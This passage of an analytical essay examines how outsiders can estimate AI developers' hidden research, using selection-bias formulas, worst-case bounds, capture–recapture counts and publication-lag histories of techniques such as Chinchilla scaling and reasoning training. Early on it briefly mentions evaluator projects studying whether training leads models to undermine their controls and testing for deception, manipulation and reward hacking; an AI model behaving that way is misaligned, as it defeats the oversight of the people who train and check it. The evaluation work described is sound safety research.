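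OpenAI's programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the programme did not keep the promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access, and thought it a good sign that OpenAI had later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, over time.

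What outsiders can learn about hidden training work from these projects depends as much on what the projects study as on the publication terms. Apollo Research will examine models during training to find out whether training encourages them to undermine their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Findings from either project could mention a training method in passing, as OpenAI's and Google's safety documents sometimes do, but neither project is meant to describe how OpenAI builds its models.

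METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because it has studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. Such a study requires looking at what the staff and agents do, how long it takes and what the results are worth. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that the company also has the most to lose from publishing this information.

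## What statistics can say about the part nobody outside sees

Evaluators inside a company may see work that they can't describe in public, so outsiders still have to judge the full set of tasks from a visible sample. Pollsters and epidemiologists have the same problem with people who don't answer surveys or never appear in medical records. Outsiders can use methods from those fields to calculate how wrong an average of the visible tasks might be and to find out how much a confident claim depends on assumptions, but they can't use them to recover the missing work.

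### How far a visible average can be off

Suppose that a developer's staff and AI agents do a large number of tasks. For task i, let yᵢ be 1 if AI can do it and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that outsiders get to see it. Each task adds pᵢ to the expected number of visible tasks and pᵢyᵢ to the expected number of visible successes. The success rate that outsiders see is therefore about

Σpᵢyᵢ / Σpᵢ = mean(p·y) / mean(p)

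The true rate is mean(y). Subtracting it leaves the selection bias:

visible − true = [mean(p·y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p) = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of p and y, which is positive if the tasks AI does well are also the ones outsiders are more likely to see. If visibility is unrelated to success, the covariance is zero and even a small sample is right on average. A given covariance causes a larger error when outsiders see a smaller share of the work, because mean(p) is smaller.

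The formula is approximate because chance affects which tasks come to light. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact version. It replaces the probability pᵢ with Rᵢ, which is 1 if outsiders saw the task and 0 if they didn't.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented example | Scale and infrastructure work | Algorithm work | All tasks |
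|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share visible to outsiders | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Visible tasks | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| AI's true success rate | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Successes among visible tasks | 12 | 56 | 68 |

Outsiders see AI succeed on 68 of 120 tasks, or about 57%, when the true rate is 38%. The formula gives the same gap. The mean of p·y is 0.068, and subtracting 0.12 × 0.38 leaves a covariance of 0.0224. Dividing that by 0.12 gives 0.187, or about 19 percentage points. Within each kind of work, AI succeeds equally often on hidden and visible tasks. The whole error comes from the mix of tasks, because algorithm work is a fifth of all tasks but two-thirds of those outsiders see.

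The bias can also go the other way. If the company disclosed only 1% of its algorithm work, outsiders would see about 42 tasks and a success rate of 32%, which is below the true rate. It isn't obvious which case is closer to the truth. Algorithm work makes better papers than cluster repairs do, but companies also have the most reason to keep it secret.

Meng rewrites the exact formula as a product of three numbers:

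visible − true = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being visible and being a success, f is the visible share of the tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of y. In the invented example, the product is 0.142 × 2.71 × 0.485, which is again 0.187.

Even a very large sample can be inaccurate if inclusion in it is slightly correlated with what is being measured. Using a survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The 120 visible tasks in the invented example give an even less accurate estimate, typically missing the true rate by about as much as seven tasks drawn at random would.

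Meng could estimate the correlation because the election revealed the true result. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, nobody can estimate it from the visible sample alone. AI companies hold no equivalent of an election, so outsiders can't correct their figures afterwards. Collecting more papers of the same sort would help very little, but an embedded evaluator who drew 100 tasks at random from a company's internal records would usually come within ten percentage points of the true rate.

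### The widest possible range

Outsiders who are unwilling to assume anything about the hidden tasks can still put limits on the true rate. In the invented example, 68 tasks are known successes and 880 are hidden. If AI failed on all the hidden tasks, the total would be 68 successes out of 1,000, and if it succeeded on all of them, 948. The true rate therefore lies between about 7% and 95%. In general, if m is the success rate among visible tasks,

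f × m ≤ true rate ≤ f × m + (1 − f)

The economist Charles Manski proposed these worst-case bounds in 1989. One of the original problems was estimating how many homeless people had a home six months later, when researchers could find only some of them again. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the range is exactly as wide as the missing share, which here is 88 points. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) stresses that a larger sample doesn't narrow the range unless a smaller share of the data is missing.

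The calculation also assumes that outsiders know what share of the tasks they see, and they don't. If they saw 0.1% of the tasks instead of 12%, the same 57% success rate would be compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 0.06% to 99.96%.

A range of 7% to 95% doesn't help anyone decide how fast AI research is speeding up. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting errors were too large to be of use. The range does show, however, that almost all the precision in a narrower figure must come from assumptions. Under what Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

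The table applies several assumptions to the invented example, where the true rate is 38%.

| Assumption about the hidden tasks | Resulting rate | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% to 95% | Nothing to check, but they need to know the visible share |
| AI does no better on them than on visible tasks | 7% to 57% | Partly, from tests on unpublished work |
| AI's success rate on them is within 20 points of the visible rate | 39% to 74% | No |
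| AI does equally well on hidden and visible tasks of the same kind | 38%, if the mix of work is known | The mix roughly, the success rates no |
| AI does equally well on hidden and visible tasks overall | 57% | No |

The third assumption's range excludes the true answer, even though the assumption sounds cautious. In this example, AI succeeds on only 35% of the hidden tasks, 21 points below the visible rate. The fourth assumption gives the right answer only because the invented numbers satisfy it. Staff surveys and job advertisements could give outsiders a rough idea of the mix of work, but not of whether AI does equally well on the hidden part.

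People who quote a score on public tasks as a measure of AI research in general are assuming, often without noticing, that the unseen tasks are like the public ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Molinari points out that data can't refute it, because it concerns only cases that nobody has observed.

Data can show that some assumptions are false. Manski describes three doctors whose records put their patients' survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. Assuming all three treat similar patients equally well, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. If the ranges had not overlapped, that assumption would have been wrong.

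The same reasoning could combine an open developer with a closed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open developer shows outsiders 60% of its tasks and AI succeeds on 40% of those. AI's success rate across all of that developer's tasks is then between 24% and 64%. If AI were equally useful at both companies, the closed developer's range would shrink from 7–95% to 24–64%. But the narrower range would come entirely from the open developer's data. The closed developer's own range is so wide that almost any open developer's range would overlap with it, so checking for overlap would rarely reveal that the assumption was false. Molinari also warns that a wrong assumption can produce a misleadingly narrow range, which is easy to mistake for good evidence.

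### Estimating hidden techniques from two lists

Worst-case bounds need a known total. Biologists who can't count all the animals in an area estimate the total instead. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of the population. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

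N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For AI, the two catches would be lists of training techniques that two developers had found independently. If one list has 40 techniques, the other has 30, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the lists contain 58 different techniques, so about 42 would be on neither. If 20 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 60, with only 10 on neither list.

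*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out the assumptions behind this estimate. The population must not change between the two catches, and every member must have the same nonzero chance of being caught. The two catches must be independent, with no errors in matching members between them. The search for AI techniques probably breaks all of these conditions.

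#### Why the overlap is too large

Independence is the assumption that most obviously fails. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied lists of drug users in England, where courts and police refer people to treatment. They argue that a person who reaches the second list this way has been "precaptured" and provides no information about the size of the population, like a fish set aside from the first net and counted again in the second.

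Engineers who change companies have the same effect. Suppose the estimate of 100 techniques is correct, and the second developer then hires people who bring eight techniques from the first. Its list grows to 38 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 40 × 38 / 20 = 76. The number of hidden techniques appears to drop from 42 to 18, although nobody has discovered or disclosed any of them.

Rumours have the same effect, and so does distillation when a rival's outputs contain clues to how the rival trained its model. An outsider who knew which eight techniques had arrived this way could leave them out, but companies rarely say where they got an idea. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) calls this "source correlation" and includes both planned and unplanned communication between lists.

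The overlap would be too large even if the companies never communicated, because both will tend to find the techniques that are easier to find. Such unequal chances are enough to make two lists depend on each other, according to *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*. In another invented case, 50 of 100 techniques are easy to find and 50 are hard, and each company finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 35, and on average they share 18.5. The estimate is 66 instead of 100, and most of the techniques it misses are hard ones.

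The estimate can also be too high. Barnett traced 24 innovations in Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3, with five in common, which would give an estimate of about 82. But DeepSeek used a mixture of experts and Meta avoided one, so their lists differ partly because of design choices rather than a large pool of undiscovered methods. Lists from different years would also overlap less, because developers keep inventing techniques and dropping old ones. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap, since one more or one fewer shared innovation would move it to 68 or 102.

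Two lists give no way to check whether they are independent, so a third is supposed to help. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found that eight of nine studies using the method had only two lists. However, Jones and colleagues could not determine the total even with three lists, which contained 192,551 drug users in all. Four statistical models, each allowing for different links between the lists, fitted the data perfectly but gave estimates ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model would have picked the one that gave 927,000, which was more than three times an earlier published estimate and which experts considered infeasible.

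*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recommends that researchers publish no estimate if they can't find an appropriate assumption about the unobserved part of the population. Outsiders would have to know how ideas spread between companies before they could defend such an assumption about AI techniques.

#### Techniques that neither company would publish

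Outsiders would have to compile their lists mainly from papers and reports, so a technique that neither company would ever publish wouldn't appear on either list. The lists of 40 and 30 would be the same whether the companies had ten such techniques or ten thousand. The 100 is therefore at best an estimate of how many techniques the companies might publish.

Companies are likely to withhold the same kinds of techniques, because a technique that saves one company a lot of computing power would usually save its rivals a lot too. This statistical method is therefore least likely to count the techniques that outsiders most want counted.

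#### What counts as one technique or one task

Techniques are harder to count than animals because nobody has agreed on what counts as one technique. Computer security has a similar difficulty. Engineers look for flaws in a program by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes, a method called fuzzing. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), the fish-counting method doesn't work on fuzzing results because it isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the finds aren't independent.

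DeepSeek's remedies for V4's loss spikes could count as one technique or two. Suppose outsiders understand shared techniques better and so split each of the 12 into two. The lists then have 52 and 42 entries with 24 in common, the estimated total is 91, and the hidden part falls from 42 to 21, even though the techniques themselves are the same.

The overall success rate also depends on what counts as one task. If each of the 200 algorithm tasks in the first example were counted as four smaller tasks, with the same 70% success rate, AI's true overall success rate would be 50% instead of 38%, and a company could honestly report either figure.

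### Uses so far

Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, and researchers have used it well beyond biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions estimates of how many faults software contains and how many academic articles exist on a topic. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a software company could apply the method to its own code. One team looks for flaws and leaves them unfixed, and the company then counts how many of those flaws a second team also finds. This can work because the company can keep the teams apart and stop the code from changing.

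The application closest to AI companies is probably *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), which estimates how many organisations have open jobs and allows for links between its two sources. Neither the Stanford transparency index nor Ioannidis and colleagues' count of papers uses the overlap method or worst-case bounds. METR worked out the likely direction of selection bias in its study of software developers' speed, but did not do so for tasks inside a frontier developer.

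METR may also be the outside group best placed to try, because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff could in principle compare the two companies' internal lists of techniques, including unpublished ones, but they would still need to find out which techniques had spread from one company to the other. Both companies would also have to allow the comparison, which is unlikely because they fear leaks to rivals.

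## How long named techniques took to become public

Outsiders can estimate how long known techniques took to become public, but they can't list the ones that companies still hide.

### Five steps from first use to reproduction

A technique usually goes through five steps on its way out of a company:

1. Staff at the company first use it.
2. Outsiders get a hint of it from a rumour, a leak or an executive's remark.
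3. The developer announces it, or announces a model that depends on it.
4. Someone publishes a description good enough to reproduce it.
5. People outside the company reproduce it.

The publication lag runs from a company's first use of a technique to the first good enough public description of it. Often only the announcement has an exact date, because companies seldom say when they first used a technique and people can disagree about whether a description is good enough.

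Knowing that a result is possible can also be enough for a capable team to try to reproduce it before the method is published. DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 and published the full method in July 2021. By then, a small team of academics had come close to reproducing it from limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this case to show how ideas spread.

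### Why the recorded lags are too short

Outsiders can measure the publication lag only for techniques that companies have published. Techniques that companies haven't published yet, or never will, are missing from the data, which statisticians call censoring. An average of the known lags is therefore too low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies began using 100 techniques 24 months ago. Each technique has the same chance of becoming public in any given month, and the true average lag μ is also 24 months. After t months, the share that is public and the average lag among those techniques are

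share public = 1 − e^(−t/μ)

average recorded lag = μ − t / (e^(t/μ) − 1)

Suppose 100 techniques were developed 24 months ago, and the time each takes to become public follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. About 63 would be public by now, with an average lag of only 10 months. To recover the true mean, we add up all the waiting time, including that of the 37 unpublished techniques, and divide by the number published. This gives (63 × 10 + 37 × 24) / 63, or about 24 months. Outsiders can't make this correction without knowing that the 37 exist.

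Economists who study imitation have faced a milder version of this problem. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of how long rivals took to copy 48 new products. No imitator had appeared for 14 of them, so the researchers asked the original companies for detailed estimates of what imitation would take. They could do this because the products were on sale, but outsiders can't ask about a training technique unless they know it exists.

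Censoring also makes recent techniques seem to become public sooner than old ones, even if the typical lag has not changed. By December 2026, for example, a technique that a company first used in January 2025 can have a recorded lag of at most 23 months.

### GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies of nine models published by Rethink Priorities, examines how other developers caught up with GPT-3. His best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. He estimated that testing the model and writing the paper took about three of those months, and that OpenAI deliberately delayed publication for the other four.

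DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. It didn't publish Gopher for another year, and Cottier estimates that nine months of that wait were avoidable. Both companies seem to have delayed publication partly because they didn't want many people to have a powerful model too soon. Long delays therefore began well before DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers.

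The first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Cottier counted a model as a copy if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B barely qualified, because its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. Cottier admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and with a stricter one the wait would have been longer.

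Cottier thinks the cost of compute and the shortage of experienced engineers contributed most to this delay, and missing information contributed little. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, while the run for OPT-175B, Meta's replication two years later, cost about $1.7 million, partly because Meta had newer chips.

OpenAI did not release its training code for GPT-3, and Cottier estimated how much this delayed other teams. Open code helps a small team more than a large company that already has its own. With it, Meta might have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (his 90% interval is one to six weeks). EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to copy GPT-3 but stopped at a 20-billion-parameter model, might have saved two months (one to six months). It lost perhaps another four weeks because it had no large dataset and no code to prepare one.

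Cottier estimates that publishing the training settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy such a model, though the figure could be from 1% to 20%.

The leading companies already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google did not know how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they would improve with size. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to find this out (range: one to 18 months). If so, OpenAI could have given its strongest rivals most of what they needed by showing what GPT-3 could do, even if it had withheld every technical detail.

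The savings in this history are guesses, though the release dates are firm. Cottier consulted about 30 experts but warned that many of his conclusions rested more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence. A few months before the GPT-4 report came out, he also forecast, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models.

### The Chinchilla rule

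DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in March 2022. Four years later, Buck claimed in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had known the result before DeepMind published it. Buck talks regularly to staff at both companies and may well be right, but the post gives no evidence and doesn't say when they learned it.

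In 2021 Sam Altman answered questions at an online meeting of about 250 people, most of them from the LessWrong forum. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, citing an attendee's notes, reports that Altman expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need far more computing power.

This fits the Chinchilla rule surprisingly well. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula C ≈ 6ND gives

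C ≈ 120N², so N ≈ √(C/120)

With ten times GPT-3's compute, or 3.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the best model size is about 160 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. OpenAI's 2020 rule would have put it at about 960 billion.

The notes are weak evidence, though. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the attendee removed the notes at Altman's request. According to the notes, he also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model accepted images. In a forum discussion, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one participant asked whether Altman had said that OpenAI would train its next model for longer, or whether people had inferred it from his remarks about size and compute.

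*Is the scaling race finally on?*, published a week after DeepMind's paper, argued that OpenAI must have noticed the problem with its own rule because it had stopped making its models larger. The argument relies partly on the same hints about GPT-4's size, so it isn't independent confirmation. If OpenAI knew by the time of Altman's meeting, it was roughly half a year ahead of the public.

DeepMind probably didn't know the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data when it finished training Gopher in December 2020, because it trained the model on too little text for its size. If so, it discovered and published the rule within about 15 months. If OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule, they kept it secret only until DeepMind published. When several companies find the same technique, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it, however secretive the others are.

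Careful outside checks took another two years. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted DeepMind's curve in *Chinchilla scaling* and found errors in its estimates. Their corrected curve fitted the data better and agreed with DeepMind's other methods. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's older rule in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to three details, including how the experimenters had tuned the optimizer at each model size. Once they corrected these, the two rules agreed. Developers had the right advice from March 2022, but errors in part of the published calculation went uncorrected until outsiders repeated it.

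### Mixture of experts

The idea of a mixture of experts in large language models was never secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a January 2017 paper, by a team mostly at Google, as an example of the design. Outsiders didn't know whether it worked well enough for a frontier developer to depend on it. Around the time of the Chinchilla paper, a commenter on LessWrong doubted that it did, because Chinese developers had invested heavily in such models and seemed to have gained little from them.

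OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before its release, or around August 2022, according to Buck. If the leaked account of the design is right, OpenAI had by then already trained a very large mixture of experts. The first hint came in January 2023, two months before the release, when Patel and Wong say their publication outlined GPT-4's design. Their longer account followed six months later.

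Open-weight developers then described their own designs. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, in December 2023. It published a paper on the model in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own design. OpenAI disclosed the design of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which are also mixtures of experts, in August 2025, but it has not published GPT-4's.

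The lag depends on what counts as the technique. The general idea of a mixture of experts was public more than five years before OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4. If the leak is right, OpenAI has kept its own version unpublished for at least 52 months. A rival could have learned from the 2017 paper how to build a mixture of experts, but not that it was worth spending tens of millions of dollars on one.

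### Reasoning training

In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, said to solve school-level mathematics problems. *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* also dates the breakthrough to 2023, and describes it as combining a language model, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for planning and checking an answer. Neither account gives a start date for the work. OpenAI had published some related research on improving models' mathematics in May 2023.

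OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and that more training and more thinking time improved the results. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data, and it hid the model's reasoning from users, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Outsiders had to guess what OpenAI had not disclosed about o1. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, concluded in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that OpenAI had certainly used some kind of search, in which a system explores many possible lines of text, and that it might run several models at once.

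DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper describing a much simpler method. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had only been through pre-training and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. One rule rewarded correct answers and another rewarded putting the reasoning in the right format. No person or model scored the individual reasoning steps.

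The learning rule compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. With this rule, R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work.

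R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it collected about 800,000 good answers to train on, and finished with more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. DeepSeek also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning had not worked well, and neither had a tree search. OpenAI had published none of this about o1. DeepSeek let users read the full reasoning and released the weights, but not the training data or code.

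R1 shows that reasoning training can work without search, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 the same way. Moonshot published a similar recipe for its reasoning model in the same week, so several teams could probably have developed the main ideas. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect at a far smaller scale than R1, using the method to teach a small model a number puzzle for about $30.

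Epoch AI notes that several developers followed o1 with similar models within months, some using much less compute. It estimates total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

R1 also let other developers copy its reasoning ability without using its training method, because they could train their models on its visible reasoning. According to Epoch AI, a model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest such model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. OpenAI made this kind of copying much harder by hiding o1's reasoning.

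The release dates of o1 and R1 are firm, but the date of OpenAI's first use is uncertain. If the Q* reports were about the same work, OpenAI was using the method by November 2023, at least 14 months before DeepSeek published a reproducible description. Buck adds a secondhand story that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, which, if true, means OpenAI didn't realise how valuable its secret was.

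### Techniques from 2024 to 2026

Some techniques are public from the start. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced the Muon optimizer in late 2024 while competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest run on eight chips. Moonshot published a paper in February 2025 on how to make Muon work for larger models, and that July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version, about nine months after Muon was introduced. DeepSeek then used Muon for V4 in 2026. Closed developers don't name their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted Muon sooner or not at all.

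Moonshot took about the same time to move its own new form of attention from the small model of October 2025 to Kimi K3.

Character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, still has no full public description. In June 2024, Anthropic outlined the method and said it had first used it for Claude 3, released that March. In May 2026, Buck still considered it a central example of something outsiders know little about, particularly how developers combine it with the reinforcement learning that improves a model's abilities.

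Failures can also stay private. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned much earlier than outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not bring enormous gains. Such a finding does not lead to a product launch, so outsiders have no announcement to date it by.

The table gives the date of each step. "None" means that no such event is known by December 2026.

| Technique | First internal use | First outside hint | Announcement | Reproducible description | Outside reproduction | How firm |
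|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About October 2019 | January 2020, OpenAI's scaling rule | May 2020 | May 2020 | May 2022, OPT-175B | First use is Cottier's guess; the rest is firm |
| Chinchilla rule | After December 2020 at DeepMind; unknown at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2021, Altman's remarks | March 2022 | March 2022 | 2024 | Publication is firm; rivals' earlier knowledge is hearsay |
| GPT-4's mixture of experts | By August 2022 | January 2023 | None | None | None | The design comes from a leak |
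| Reasoning training | By November 2023 | November 2023 | September 2024, o1 | January 2025, by DeepSeek | January 2025, small scale | Releases are firm; first use rests on press reports |
| Character training | By March 2024 | None | June 2024 | None | None | Anthropic gave the dates |
| Muon | Late 2024, in public | Not secret | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | February 2025, Moonshot | Firm for open developers only |
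| Moonshot's attention | By October 2025 | None | October 2025 | October 2025 | 2026, design only | Publication is firm; first use is unknown |

Three techniques in the table began as company secrets and later had a reproducible public description. The lags were about seven months for GPT-3, at most 15 for the Chinchilla rule and at least 14 for reasoning training, an average of about 12. GPT-4's mixture of experts has gone at least 52 months without such a description, and character training at least 33. Including those two at their current lengths doubles the average to about 24 months, and it will keep rising until someone publishes them. Five well-known cases are too few to represent all techniques, and people remember these because they mattered, but they show how much the average can change when unpublished techniques are included.

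### How fast other industries leak

In 1985 Mansfield published a survey of 100 American companies on how quickly their rivals learned about new technology. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and the details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

The completed lags in the table are close to that, but Mansfield asked when rivals knew, while the table records when everyone could know. If Buck is right about Chinchilla, OpenAI and Anthropic had the result before DeepMind published it. AI companies may therefore learn each other's methods about as fast as the companies Mansfield studied did, or faster, while the public waits much longer.

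Mansfield also found that copying the 48 products took on average about 70% of the time and 65% of the cost of inventing them. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the original company had know-how that no patent revealed. AI developers have a similar advantage from the failed experiments and engineering experience they leave out of their papers. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's technique on the day of release would still need a new training run, which might take three months.

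Studies that use a different event to mark the leak can get much longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how research spread between American companies. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations would be a poor way to measure how quickly training methods leak, because engineers can use an idea long before anyone cites it, and a technique that a company never writes up can't be cited.

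Buck guessed that working inside an AI company today gives an advantage equal to seeing about two and a half months into the future, and some company staff gave similar answers. The guess is weak evidence of how long a training technique stays hidden, because it covers the value of all inside information for making AI safe, and Buck considered algorithms the least important part of that. It also covers models and plans that companies soon announce, which shortens the figure. Buck expects the advantage to shrink while companies race to release their models, then perhaps grow sharply if one company gets far enough ahead to stop releasing its best.

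## What the gap between open and closed models says about the delay

The dates in the previous section cover only techniques that outsiders eventually noticed. Researchers can measure the capability gap more regularly, because test scores exist for nearly every released model. This gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A gap of only a few months might mean that closed developers know little that outsiders don't.

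### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI compared when the first model of any kind and the first open-weight model reached the same score. Open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. There was no gap for part of 2024, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

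In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method. For each day t from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found s, the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Then

gap on day t = t − s

and the average over all the days was four months. To decide what "significantly better" means, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random draws of the test scores. If the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, it has caught up.

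For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. On the scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the recalculations and lost clearly to GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December, the gap would be a little over four months.

This rule favours open-weight models. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average delay rose to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer delay. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best closed models gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8 points.

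The rise from about three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, since the two estimates use different methods and the second falls well inside the first one's interval.

### Rival estimates

An analysis of 17 tests in 2026 measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open-weight model passing the same one. The gap was four to six months on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

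*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses new tests for each. It sets the best result of each era at 100 and weights the tests equally. In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

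Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras is a very small sample, and the last drop was only 29% to 44%, depending on which pair of models is compared.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had the best open-weight score on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer such simulations. It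 also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks and to a six-month-old one overall.

Two other estimates use different data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

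| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3.5 |
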